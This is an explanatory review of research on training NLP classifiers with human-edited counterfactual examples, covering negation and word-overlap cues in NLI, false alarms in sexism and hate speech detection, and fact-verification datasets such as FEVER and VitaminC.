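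Some of the gap may still be unrelated to negation. Joshi and He's RoBERTa model was also 3.8 points less accurate on MNLI as a whole after training on CAD, which is about half of the gap on either test. Because the MNLI subset leaves out contradictions, any model that predicts contradiction too often will do badly on it, whatever the reason. Comparing the models on pairs with neither a negation word nor a contradiction label would help, but the paper doesn't report this. Both studies also used the same edited pairs, so only the training was repeated, not the editing.

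The stronger negation cue probably doesn't explain why CAD gave no advantage on ordinary MNLI pairs. Most MNLI hypotheses with "no" are contradictions, so relying on the word would usually help. The 54 exceptions in the sample that Bowman and colleagues examined make up about 0.6 percent of the pairs, so losing 8 points of accuracy on them would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Including "not" and "n't" would raise that figure but also add contradictions on which the cue helps. The cue could do more harm in text such as medical notes, which often list symptoms that a patient doesn't have.

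### Word overlap

Editors can strengthen another cue, word overlap between premise and hypothesis, when they turn a hypothesis into an entailment. Suppose the premise is "A man in a red hat is playing a guitar on the street" and the neutral hypothesis is "A man is playing a guitar for money". The easiest edit is to delete "for money", since the premise doesn't mention it. Before the edit, six of the hypothesis's eight words appear in the premise; afterward, all six do. If many editors do this, a model can learn that a hypothesis made up of the premise's words is an entailment.

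Joshi and He looked at pairs in which more than 90 percent of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. A larger share of these pairs were entailments in the CAD set than in the originals.

It is less clear whether this hurt the models. Joshi and He tested them on examples from HANS, a challenge set, where the premise and hypothesis share most of their words but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer thanked the judge," though both use the same words. Models trained on CAD and models trained on ordinary SNLI pairs both scored below 10 percent. Both seem to have relied heavily on word overlap already, so CAD had little room to make the problem visibly worse.

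### Telling revisions from originals

BERT was not the only classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained to tell originals from revisions. The table gives the percentage correct for all three:

| Classifier | Film reviews | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SVM | 67.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
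| BERT | 77.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

The SVM and Naive Bayes ignore word order, so the editors' choice of words alone must have given away many of the revised reviews.

BERT's low scores on sentence pairs don't rule out new cues there, because a word can be strongly tied to one label without helping a detector. In the invented example, 46 of the 600 new hypotheses contain a negation word, compared with 12 of the 300 originals. A detector's best answer is "revised" whether or not a hypothesis contains a negation word, since that is right for 46 of the 58 hypotheses with one and 554 of the 842 without. Negation therefore doesn't improve its accuracy, even though 87 percent of the new negated hypotheses are contradictions.

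BERT's success at recognising edited film reviews also doesn't show that the edits revealed the sentiment. Editors made negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative, so knowing that a review was edited doesn't by itself reveal its label. A trace of editing becomes a sentiment cue only if it is more common in one direction, for example if editors favoured a particular word when making reviews positive.

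### When edits can remove a single-word cue

*Competency Problems* gives a theory of how edits change the link between a word and a label. Gardner and colleagues start from their model of biased collection, in which *r* is the probability of discarding a text that combines a given word with one of two labels. An editor then changes some of the remaining texts. Two further quantities, both measured among the edited texts that contain the word, determine the result:

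- *s*, the edit sensitivity, is the share whose label changed.
- *e* is the share in which the editor added the word.

The share of the favoured label among these edited texts is then [1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*). This is easier to understand as a distance from an even split, because the formula can be rearranged to

distance after editing = distance before editing × (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*).

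So a word stops predicting the label in the edited texts if it had no link to the label in the originals, if *e* is 1, or if *s* is one half. If *e* were 1 for every word, an edited text would share no words with its original and would hardly count as an edit. The remaining option is to flip the label half the time, which is why they give their advice about edited texts used alone.

The result is different for CAD, which also includes the originals. Suppose 80 percent of the original texts containing a word have one label, and the word is equally common in the edited texts. The formula then gives these shares:

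| Editing | Edited texts alone | Originals and edited texts |
|---|---|---|
| Always flip the label, never add the word | 20% | 50% |
| Always flip the label, with 40% of the word's uses newly added | 32% | 56% |
| Flip the label half the time, never add the word | 50% | 65% |

Always flipping the label works best for CAD, while flipping half the time leaves half of the original imbalance in the combined set.

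Gardner and colleagues compared the theory with expert edits of BoolQ questions and IMDb reviews. In the BoolQ edits, the median word had an edit sensitivity of 0.43, close to one half. Many words in the original questions predicted a "yes" answer, but almost none had a detectable link to either answer in the edited questions. In the IMDb edits, every label changed and the links between words and labels remained. Both results fit the formula, although two datasets are a limited test.

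The theory can't account for new cues such as "not". It assumes that whether an editor adds a word is unrelated to the text's label, so a word with no link to a label before editing can't acquire one. An editor who adds "not" to make contradictions violates this assumption. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can bias previously unbiased data, and that human editors can't realistically meet the assumption. They therefore treat the result as a guideline and advise researchers to check during editing for words that predict a label.

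### Favourite words in film reviews

Gardner and colleagues also provide a statistical test for this kind of check. For two labels, it calculates *z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of times a word occurs and *p* is the share of those occurrences under one label. The score is higher when a larger share of the word's occurrences fall under that label or when the word is more common. For example, if a word occurs 1,000 times, a score of 19.4 means about 81 percent of its occurrences have the same label.

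*CORE* applies the test to the 1,700 IMDb originals, first combined with the human revisions and then with revisions written by a language model:

| Word | With human revisions | With machine revisions |
|---|---|---|
| great | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| best | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| bad | 16.9 | 10.5 |
| worst | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| terrible | 15.4 | 10.6 |

Common opinion words are much more strongly linked to labels in the human-edited set than in the machine-revised set. Editors who replace "bad" with "great" in many reviews would produce this pattern. But the machine revisions are a poor baseline, because a manual check found wrong labels in 41 percent of a sample. If a review labelled positive still contains "terrible", the link between "terrible" and the negative label weakens without any improvement in the data. A set of unedited reviews of the same size would have been a better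 comparison.

A sentiment classifier should use these words, unlike "horror". But it may learn to rely too much on "great" and then misclassify a review that calls the cast great and the film a waste of time.

### Can editors avoid the problem?

Hiring more editors reduces the effect of personal habits, such as one person's favourite word. But Gardner and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove habits that most editors share, including those that come from the instructions. Hundreds of people edited the SNLI and IMDb data, and adding "not" is probably one of the shared habits.

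Editing doesn't always strengthen the negation cue. When Bowman and colleagues had annotators write NLI hypotheses from scratch, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. When annotators edited copies of the premise instead, none of the four words most closely tied to a label was a negation word.

The starting text may explain the difference. A long Wikipedia sentence contains many details to change, and one annotator made a contradiction by changing only "promote" to "demote". The researchers also gave their annotators regular feedback and discouraged repeated patterns. This may have helped, but the people writing from scratch received the feedback too.

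*CORE* reports that people editing MNLI hypotheses used fewer simple reversals when they were shown three related sentences that a program had retrieved. People edited 200 hypotheses with or without these sentences, and the interface told both groups not to rely only on negations and antonyms. For the premise "You never call", someone without the retrieved sentences reversed it to "You always call or webcam", while someone with them wrote "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!"

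Their edits were also much larger, with an average edit distance of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 without the retrieved sentences. The editors differed too. Crowd workers had done poor work with the retrieved sentences, so the researchers gave that version of the task to computer science graduate students, who might have written more varied edits even without the sentences.

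## What did human edits do for hate speech and sexism classifiers?

Researchers have also collected human edits to train classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. These classifiers can leave abuse online by missing it, or flag so much that a moderator may delete a post by someone who only mentioned their religion or complained about an insult. Training on edits improved results on posts from other sources, even when the training sets were the same size, but it also made most of the classifiers flag more harmless posts that mention women or minorities.

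### Two collections of edits

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers take the sexism out of sexist texts. The texts came from earlier Twitter datasets, tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but", and psychological questionnaires that measure sexist attitudes. Five workers first judged each text using a codebook, under which a text could be sexist because of what it claimed (for example, that women make bad leaders) or because it insulted someone for their sex. The workers disagreed with many of the existing labels, and found only 278 of 678 tweets from a dataset of "hostile" sexism to be sexist.

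Other workers then edited the sexist texts to make them non-sexist, for 20 cents per edit. Their instructions resembled those of Kaushik and colleagues. Given the sentence "women are usually not as smart as men", a worker could delete "not" or replace "smart" with "tall". The workers produced 2,247 edits of 1,303 texts, and the researchers discarded the 2.3 percent that raters still found sexist. Nobody edited harmless posts to make them sexist.

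The hate speech edits come from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Twenty trained annotators, supervised by two experts, wrote posts designed to fool a RoBERTa classifier trained on eleven public datasets. The researchers retrained the classifier on these posts, and the annotators then tried to fool the new version. After four rounds they had 41,255 posts, 54 percent of them hateful. In rounds two to four, half of the posts were edited versions of the other half. Some edits made hateful posts non-hateful, and others did the reverse.

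The annotators made the edits without seeing the classifier's predictions. Their instructions were to keep the post realistic, make it clearly fit the new label, vary the edits as much as possible, and change as little as those three aims allowed. Kaushik and colleagues had not asked their annotators for variety. Common edits changed the target (from "black people" to "the local council"), changed the sentiment ("It's wonderful having gay people round here"), negated the attack, or quoted the hateful statement to criticise it. A second annotator checked every edit.

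Vidgen and colleagues tested their classifiers on HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of 3,728 short posts divided into 29 tests, each for one kind of hateful or harmless post. Accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first classifier to 95 percent for the last. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the edits, because the later classifiers also learned from more posts and from harder ones.

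Comparing single rounds comes a little closer. Round one had no edits and round two was half edits, and their training sets were similar in size (about 8,900 and 8,000 posts). The table gives macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for RoBERTa trained on one round and tested on each of the four. The F1 score for a label combines how often the classifier is right when it chooses that label with the share of the label's true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two labels, so a classifier can't do well by ignoring one of them.

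| Trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (no edits) | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 (half edits) | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

The classifier trained on round two does far better on rounds three and four. However, half the posts in those rounds are also edits, so a classifier that has never seen an edit is at a disadvantage. Before round two, the annotators also received a list of known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, which probably made their unedited posts more useful too.

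### Replacing original posts with edits

To isolate the effect of the edits, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, compared training sets of the same size with and without edits, using both collections and Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews. They replaced some of the original texts with edits, so that edits made up half of the hate speech and film review sets. Because the sexism edits went in only one direction, that set was half original sexist posts, a quarter original harmless posts and a quarter edited posts.

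The researchers trained BERT and a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. They kept edits out of all the test sets, so the classifiers couldn't gain by recognising an editor's style. For sexism, the out-of-domain posts came from a 2021 competition called EXIST. For hate speech, they came from a 2019 competition on tweets about immigrants and women. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs, after training on originals only and then on CAD:

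| Task | Classifier | Same source | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | BERT | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Sexism | Logistic regression | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Sentiment | Logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 |

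Every score fell on test data from the same source as the training data and rose on test data from the other source. CAD should produce this pattern if it removes cues that work in only one dataset.

Sen and colleagues report that all six out-of-domain gains are statistically significant. But their test compares two classifiers' predictions on the same posts, so it gives little indication of how much the scores would change if the classifiers were retrained. BERT's 10-point gain for sexism is probably too large to be due to random variation in training. Its gains of 2 and 3 points on the other tasks are less certain because the study doesn't report how much scores varied between runs.

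As the share of edits in the logistic regression's training data grew, its scores on the original source fell steadily. Its out-of-domain scores rose at first and then fell, and were best when edits and ordinary posts were about equal in number. Sen and colleagues suggest that with too many edits, a classifier starts to learn cues specific to the edits.

They also tested whether the classifiers still performed well after changes that don't affect the label, such as replacing words with synonyms. They conclude that CAD neither helped nor hurt. That fits the results for sexism and sentiment, but for hate speech, the changes lowered BERT's score by 8 points when it was trained on CAD (from 0.93 to 0.85) and by only 2 when it was trained on originals (from 0.98 to 0.96).

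### Changing the target or changing the claim

In social science, a "construct" is what a measurement is meant to capture, such as sexism. Sen and colleagues call an edit construct-driven if it changes the words they take to express the construct, such as replacing "women" with "people" in a sexist post. These words are gender words for sexism, identity terms and slurs for hate speech, and words like "awful" for sentiment. All other edits are construct-agnostic, including adding or removing a negation and adding a hedge like "perhaps".

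A program sorted the edits by comparing each edited text with its original. If any word the editor had added or deleted was on the word list for the relevant construct, the edit counted as construct-driven. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the program on 89. By this method, 79 percent of the sexism edits were construct-driven, compared with 98 percent of the sentiment edits and 23 percent of the hate speech edits.

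The hate speech figure is probably too low. One of the study's examples changes the target of an insult from "immigrants" to "my brother", and a list built around slurs could easily miss that. Another 21 percent of the hate speech edits changed gender words, often presumably because the target was women, but the study didn't count these edits as construct-driven on that basis alone. So the construct-agnostic group for hate speech probably contains many edits that changed the target.

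To compare the two kinds of edit, the researchers trained BERT with construct-driven edits only, construct-agnostic edits only, or equal numbers of both. They had too few edits of some kinds to fill half of the training set, so edits made up only 10 to 20 percent of it. They left out sentiment because almost none of its edits were construct-agnostic. For sexism, construct-driven edits gave the best out-of-domain scores, particularly at the higher share. For hate speech, using both kinds worked best. Construct-agnostic edits alone had mixed results.

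The hate speech result agrees with Joshi and He's finding that more varied edits work better in NLI. The sexism result doesn't, possibly because construct-driven edits make a classifier treat gender words as a sign of sexism. This can raise its score on a test set in which many posts that mention women are sexist, even if it hasn't learned what makes a post sexist.

### Harmless posts that mention women or minorities

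In their 2022 study of unintended bias, Sen and colleagues tested that possibility with the same training sets. They took the posts in the two out-of-domain sets that contain a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech), and counted how many harmless ones each classifier flagged. They did the same with HateCheck, using only its posts about women for the sexism classifiers. In the table, each cell gives the result after training on originals only, then on CAD:

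| Classifier | Test posts | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | Social media | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | Social media | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| Hate speech, BERT | Social media | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | Social media | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
| Sexism, BERT | HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
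| Sexism, logistic regression | HateCheck | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |
| Hate speech, BERT | HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | HateCheck | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |

Training on CAD raised the false alarm rate in seven of the eight comparisons. The BERT sexism classifier wrongly flagged about 170 of the 1,046 harmless social media posts when trained without CAD and about 390 when trained with it. Training with CAD also helped it catch far more of the sexist posts, so its macro F1 still rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

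Some of that improvement could come from flagging more posts. A classifier scores each post and flags those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also produces more false alarms. We can estimate the effect for the sexism BERT trained on originals if we assume that the scores of sexist and harmless posts form bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold until the model flags 37 percent of the harmless posts would let it catch about 62 percent of the sexist ones, up from 36 percent. The CAD model catches 67 percent. The macro F1 of the originals-only model would rise to about 0.62, so more than half of the gain from CAD could come from a lower threshold.

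The same calculation gives a better result for CAD in hate speech. If BERT trained on originals flagged 43 percent of the harmless posts, as the CAD model does, it would catch about 63 percent of the hateful ones, compared with the CAD model's 76 percent. So the hate speech edits seem to have made BERT better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, while the sexism edits mostly made it more likely to flag any post. On HateCheck's posts about women, the share of sexist posts that the sexism BERT flagged was 11 percentage points higher than the share of harmless posts without CAD, and 10 points higher with it.

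The label mix may explain a little of this, but the edits themselves probably matter more. Sexist posts made up 44 percent of the original sexism training set and 50 percent of the CAD version, and a classifier trained on a larger share of sexist posts tends to flag more posts as sexist.

### Why the edits had this effect

One pair in the sexism data consists of a sexist post, "Females should not commentate on sport", and a non-sexist edit, "AI should not commentate on sport". Only the first word differs, so a classifier can separate the two only by treating "females" as a sign of sexism or "AI" as a sign of harmlessness. But "females" isn't offensive in itself. The post is sexist because it says that women shouldn't do something. If the editor had deleted "not" instead, the result would have been "Females should commentate on sport", which mentions women without being sexist. That pair would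 have trained the classifier to look at the claim and given it a harmless example containing "females".

The problem is incomplete editing. Whether a post is sexist depends on both its target and its claim, but most editors changed only the target.

The sexism edits go in only one direction, so they also can't balance words across the labels as fully as the film review edits did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training set has 1,000 sexist and 1,000 harmless posts. "Football" occurs in 80 of the sexist posts and 20 of the harmless ones, and "women" occurs in 600 of the sexist posts and 200 of the harmless ones. We replace 500 of the harmless posts with edited versions of 500 sexist posts. Of those 500 sexist posts, 40 contain "football" and 300 contain "women". The editors leave "football" alone but remove "women" from 240 posts.

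| Word | Originals only (sexist / harmless) | With edits (sexist / harmless) | Sexist share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| football | 80 / 20 | 80 / 50 | 80% → 62% |
| women | 600 / 200 | 600 / 160 | 75% → 79% |

"Football" becomes a weaker cue, as intended, though it doesn't reach an even split. "Women" becomes a stronger cue, which happens whenever the edited posts mention women less often than the harmless posts they replace.

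The weights in Sen and colleagues' logistic regression changed in the same way. The weight of "football" as a sign of sexism fell from 2.98 to 1.25, while the weight of "women" rose from 3.67 to 6.08. The researchers count this as progress because they treat gender words as core features of sexism and "football" as a spurious one. They took their core features from the same word lists they had used to identify construct-driven edits, so it's not surprising that training on those edits gave these features more weight. When they instead chose words that predict the label in the other dataset as core features, CAD had a much smaller advantage for sexism and sentiment.

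After training on CAD, the words weighted most strongly towards "not sexist" included "people", "person", "adults", "kids" and "grownups". For hate speech, the words weighted most strongly towards "not hateful" included "food", "cars", "cats" and "dogs". These are presumably the words editors most often substituted for the target of an attack, and they became new cues, as "not" did in NLI. A classifier that relies on them could miss a sexist post just because it mentions "people" or "kids".

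Sen and colleagues found that training on construct-driven edits alone produced more false alarms on HateCheck than training on other edits, for both sexism and hate speech, as we would expect if construct-driven edits cause the false alarms. On the social media posts, construct-driven edits led to many false alarms for hate speech, but the ranking of the edit types was less clear. On posts from the same source as the training data, the logistic regression for sexism flagged 35 percent of the harmless posts after training with construct-driven edits and 23 percent after training with construct-agnostic ones. For BERT the rates were 29 and 27 percent, a difference too small to tell us much. A mixture of both kinds of edit reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering macro F1.

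### The exception on HateCheck

Only the hate speech BERT flagged fewer harmless posts after training on CAD, and only on HateCheck. Among the posts that the CAD model got right and the other model got wrong, Sen and colleagues found friendly statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that 55 percent of the hate speech edits changed words that express a positive or negative feeling. BERT had therefore seen many pairs in which the group stayed the same but the attitude towards it changed.

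That explanation is plausible, and it supports the idea that edits should change more than the target. The logistic regression didn't benefit in the same way, perhaps because it only adds up the weights of individual words and can't capture how "adore" changes the meaning of a sentence that mentions Muslims.

But HateCheck is also an unusually favourable test for this training data. Röttger and colleagues built every harmless post by minimally changing a hateful one, so that "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". The test is therefore close to a set of edited pairs, and several of its categories match the strategies that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators used. Vidgen and Waseem worked on both projects. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the weaknesses they told annotators to exploit in round two are similar to those that HateCheck tests, and they found 21 posts that match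 HateCheck posts once capital letters and punctuation are ignored. Sen and colleagues compared two BERT models trained on Vidgen and colleagues' data, only one of which was trained on the edits. On real tweets, where harmless posts aren't rewritten hateful ones, training on the edits raised false alarms from 36 to 43 percent.

Hate speech classifiers trained without CAD can also raise false alarms on identity terms. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers trained on ordinary data, and both correctly classified only about one in eight negated statements such as "No [group] deserves to die". Well-chosen edits could help, but the sexism edits made the problem worse because so many of them removed the gender word.

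### Why were there gains here and not in NLI?

Huang and colleagues found no advantage for CAD over the same amount of ordinary NLI data, but Sen and colleagues found an advantage in all six of their comparisons. RoBERTa's better pretraining can't be the main reason for the difference, since BERT also gained almost nothing on MNLI but gained 10 points in sexism detection. Training-set size doesn't explain it either. The hate speech dataset had more than 12,000 original posts, compared with about 8,300 pairs in the whole NLI training set, and the edits still helped. But none of these studies included a size-matched comparison with RoBERTa on sexism or hate speech, so the gains might be smaller with a stronger model.

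A better explanation is that the original posts had unusually misleading cues. Samory and colleagues report that in the older sexism data, a rule that labels a tweet sexist whenever it contains a gender word reached a macro F1 of 73 percent. One of the strongest signs that a tweet wasn't sexist was "Kat", the name of a woman on television whom many users had insulted in non-sexist ways. Cues like this don't help classify posts from other sources.

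In the logistic regression trained on the original hate speech posts, "love" was the strongest sign of hate and a swear word was the strongest sign of a harmless post. The word "hate" also counted as a sign of harmlessness. Annotators were probably trying to fool a classifier that associated swearing with abuse, so they wrote hateful posts in friendly language and harmless posts full of profanity. On real tweets that mention minorities, the classifier flagged 7 percent of the hateful posts and 12 percent of the harmless ones, which is worse than guessing. After training on CAD, it flagged 47 percent of the hateful posts and 31 percent of the harmless ones. The edits made a large difference partly because the classifier had learned reversed associations from the original posts.

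SNLI has strong misleading cues too, but many of them probably still work on MNLI, so removing them lowers a model's accuracy there. In sexism and hate speech, removing the cues barely lowers accuracy outside the original dataset, and can even raise it. This explanation fits the results better than any difference between the models, although no experiment has tested it directly. Researchers could test it by having people edit a random sample of ordinary posts, which would have weaker cues, and checking whether the gain shrinks.

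The choice of test posts may also have favoured CAD, especially for sexism. As Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues explain in *Overview of EXIST 2021*, the organisers searched Twitter for terms that people often use to belittle women, some of them taken from earlier research. The test posts may therefore resemble the training posts more than a random sample would. That would help a model trained on originals too. But the organisers also labelled a post sexist if it merely reported or described sexist behaviour. If a classifier flags a woman's post because she quotes an insult she received, the flag counts as correct, even though a moderator shouldn't punish her. This labelling rewards a classifier for flagging posts that mention women, and the 37 percent false alarm rate excludes flagged posts that report sexism.

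The test set also contains far more sexism than a moderator would normally see. About 53 percent of its posts with a gender word are sexist. If 50 of every 1,000 such posts were sexist instead, and BERT made errors at the rates in the table, BERT trained on the originals would catch 18 of the 50 and wrongly flag 152 harmless posts. Trained on CAD, it would catch about 34 and wrongly flag about 350. Its macro F1 would be about 0.53 with the originals and 0.46 with CAD, which reverses their ranking on the test set.

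## Did edited claims and evidence help fact verification?

In fact verification, a classifier predicts from a claim and a piece of evidence whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't settle it. The task resembles NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. An editor can therefore reverse the label by changing only the evidence.

Much of the research uses FEVER, a dataset with about 145,000 training examples. Crowd workers wrote its claims from Wikipedia articles, and sentences from Wikipedia serve as evidence.

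### Judging a claim without its evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. The model predicted the right label 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. NSMN, a leading system that also used the evidence, reached only 69.7 percent. Hypothesis-only tests revealed the same weakness in SNLI.

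The wording of the claims helped reveal which were false, because workers had made false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation. In the training data, 83 percent of the uses of "did not" are in refuted claims, although only about 20 percent of all claims are refuted. "Failed to" and "unable to" are also concentrated in refuted claims. A pretrained model might also classify false claims correctly using facts from its pretraining data, so the researchers trained an older model on the claims twice. Its accuracy was 57.3 percent with pretrained word representations and 54.1 percent with random ones, so most of the advantage seems to come from phrasing rather than knowledge of the world.

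To test models without this shortcut, they took 239 FEVER pairs and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence: Roth "is an English actor and director" | Evidence: Roth "is an American actor and director" |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Supports | Refutes |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Refutes | Supports |

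Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than guess. The resulting symmetric test set has 956 pairs. Two people labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended labels in 94 percent of cases.

BERT's accuracy was 86.2 percent on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims, but 58.3 percent on the newly generated pairs. The researchers thought a symmetric training set would cost too much, so they gave more weight to training examples in which a phrase that usually appears with one label appears with another. That raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by 3.3 points and lowered it on FEVER by 1.6.

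### Training on a few hundred symmetric pairs

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, did train on symmetric pairs. They used about 700 from a later, larger release of the set and tested on the rest. They either mixed the pairs into FEVER's training data or trained on FEVER first and on the pairs afterwards. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs:

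| Training data | BERT: FEVER | BERT: symmetric | RoBERTa: FEVER | RoBERTa: symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| FEVER mixed with the pairs | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| FEVER, then the pairs | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |

The pairs made up less than 1 percent of the mixed training set, so the amount of extra data alone can't explain gains of 4 to 9 points. RoBERTa gained more than BERT, though we would expect it to gain less if better pretraining left less to fix. Training on the pairs last helped most on the symmetric test but lowered accuracy on FEVER by 6 to 8 points. Thorne and Vlachos attribute this drop to the pairs' lack of FEVER's third label, which covers evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim. Penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for FEVER made the drop smaller.

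As with the revised film reviews, the training and test pairs come from the same project, so these gains don't show that a model would do better on other claims.

Changing the training method also raised scores on this test. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points for BERT with no new data. The method trains a claim-only model and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so that the main model gains little from learning the same cues. According to the figures in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the method lowered scores on FEVER by about 1.5 points.

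### VitaminC and Wikipedia's revision history

Two years later, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay's *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced the kind of training set that had seemed too expensive to build. It drew on Wikipedia, which people revise constantly. Each revision that changes a fact supplies two nearly identical sentences that disagree.

The researchers collected about 200 million revisions, and a BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 changed sentences that seemed likely to involve facts. Annotators judged that 107,056 of them did. Seventy native English speakers then wrote and reviewed claims. Where possible, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another with the opposite pattern. For example, one revision changed the figure for worldwide Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. One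 claim put sales below 5 million and the other put them above. The writers were told to avoid copying exact phrases or values from the evidence where possible, so that shared words wouldn't reveal the label.

This part of the dataset contains 325,724 claim–evidence pairs. Another 163,180 come from what the researchers call synthetic revisions, a slightly misleading name because people wrote these too. Annotators edited the evidence for a FEVER claim to reverse the label, then wrote a second claim so that the two claims and two versions of the evidence formed four pairs, as in the symmetric test set. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, made their revisions to correct or update an article.

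The real revisions don't always produce four claim-evidence pairs. If a revision only adds or removes information, the annotators wrote a single claim, which one version supports and the other neither supports nor refutes. The real revisions average about three pairs each, which suggests that roughly half produced four pairs and half produced two. Even so, every claim appears with both supporting and non-supporting evidence. A classifier trained on only the claims from the real revisions, without the evidence, was right 50 percent of the time, the same as always answering "supports".

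### Did VitaminC make models more accurate?

Schuster and colleagues mainly used ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares weights between its layers. The table shows accuracy for ALBERT's "xlarge" version on four test sets. Teams in a competition wrote the adversarial FEVER claims to cause errors in models trained on FEVER. ANLI is a similarly adversarial NLI dataset.

| Training data | FEVER | Adversarial FEVER | Symmetric | ANLI |
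|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 36.0 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 37.7 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1 | 80.9 | 94.8 | 40.3 |
| VitaminC | 76.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 | 42.7 |

Adding VitaminC to FEVER raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the adversarial claims and 7.7 on the symmetric pairs, but lowered it by 0.4 on ordinary FEVER claims. Accuracy on ordinary NLI also barely changed, going from 88.9 to 89.0 percent on MNLI when the researchers added VitaminC to its training data. So the gains are almost entirely on tests designed to be hard for models that use shortcuts.

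The third row adds VitaminC's roughly 371,000 training pairs to the first row's data, which makes the training set three and a half times as large. Every model trained for the same number of steps, but the smaller sets reached that number by repeating examples, so the model trained with VitaminC still had more distinct examples. The second row, which adds MNLI instead, is a better control because MNLI is slightly larger than VitaminC's training set. Adding MNLI lowered accuracy on the adversarial claims by 2.6 points, so more sentence pairs alone weren't enough to improve it.

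Schuster and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. They mixed FEVER and VitaminC in different proportions, always with 100,000 supported and refuted pairs in total, and trained three models on each mixture. As VitaminC's share grew, accuracy rose on both the adversarial and the symmetric tests. This is much better evidence for edited data than the equivalent comparison in NLI provided.

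A third of VitaminC was built the same way as the symmetric test, starting from FEVER claims, so the test is not independent. The adversarial claims are a fairer test, since other people wrote them for another purpose. But those writers were trying to fool models trained on FEVER, which puts the FEVER model at a disadvantage. That disadvantage can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained only on MNLI scored just 53.5 percent on the same claims.

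The results for BERT are less impressive. On the adversarial claims, BERT scored 63.1 percent after training on FEVER and MNLI and 64.8 percent after training on FEVER and VitaminC. An 11-point advantage for VitaminC therefore shrinks to less than 2 points. Training on VitaminC alone gave 76.2 percent. Some of the BERT runs also look odd, since adding MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER itself from 87.2 to 95.6 percent but barely changed ALBERT's. With one score for each combination of model, training data and test set, it's hard to tell how much of the difference between ALBERT and BERT is real.

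### When part of the evidence is missing

VitaminC's edits mostly swap one fact for another. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) instead studied what models do when a needed fact is missing. For example, if a claim gives an album's release date and the evidence no longer includes the year, the right answer may be that there isn't enough evidence.

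A program made these edits. It deleted either a whole sentence or part of one, such as a date, adjective or subordinate clause, using a parser to find parts whose removal would leave the sentence grammatical. To test models on the shortened evidence, human annotators judged whether it was still sufficient in 3,000 examples from FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, a dataset whose claims require evidence from several articles. In 1,000 of the examples, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT all predicted that the evidence was sufficient, and the annotators disagreed with the models on 430. In another 1,000, all three models predicted that it was insufficient, and the annotators agreed on 972.

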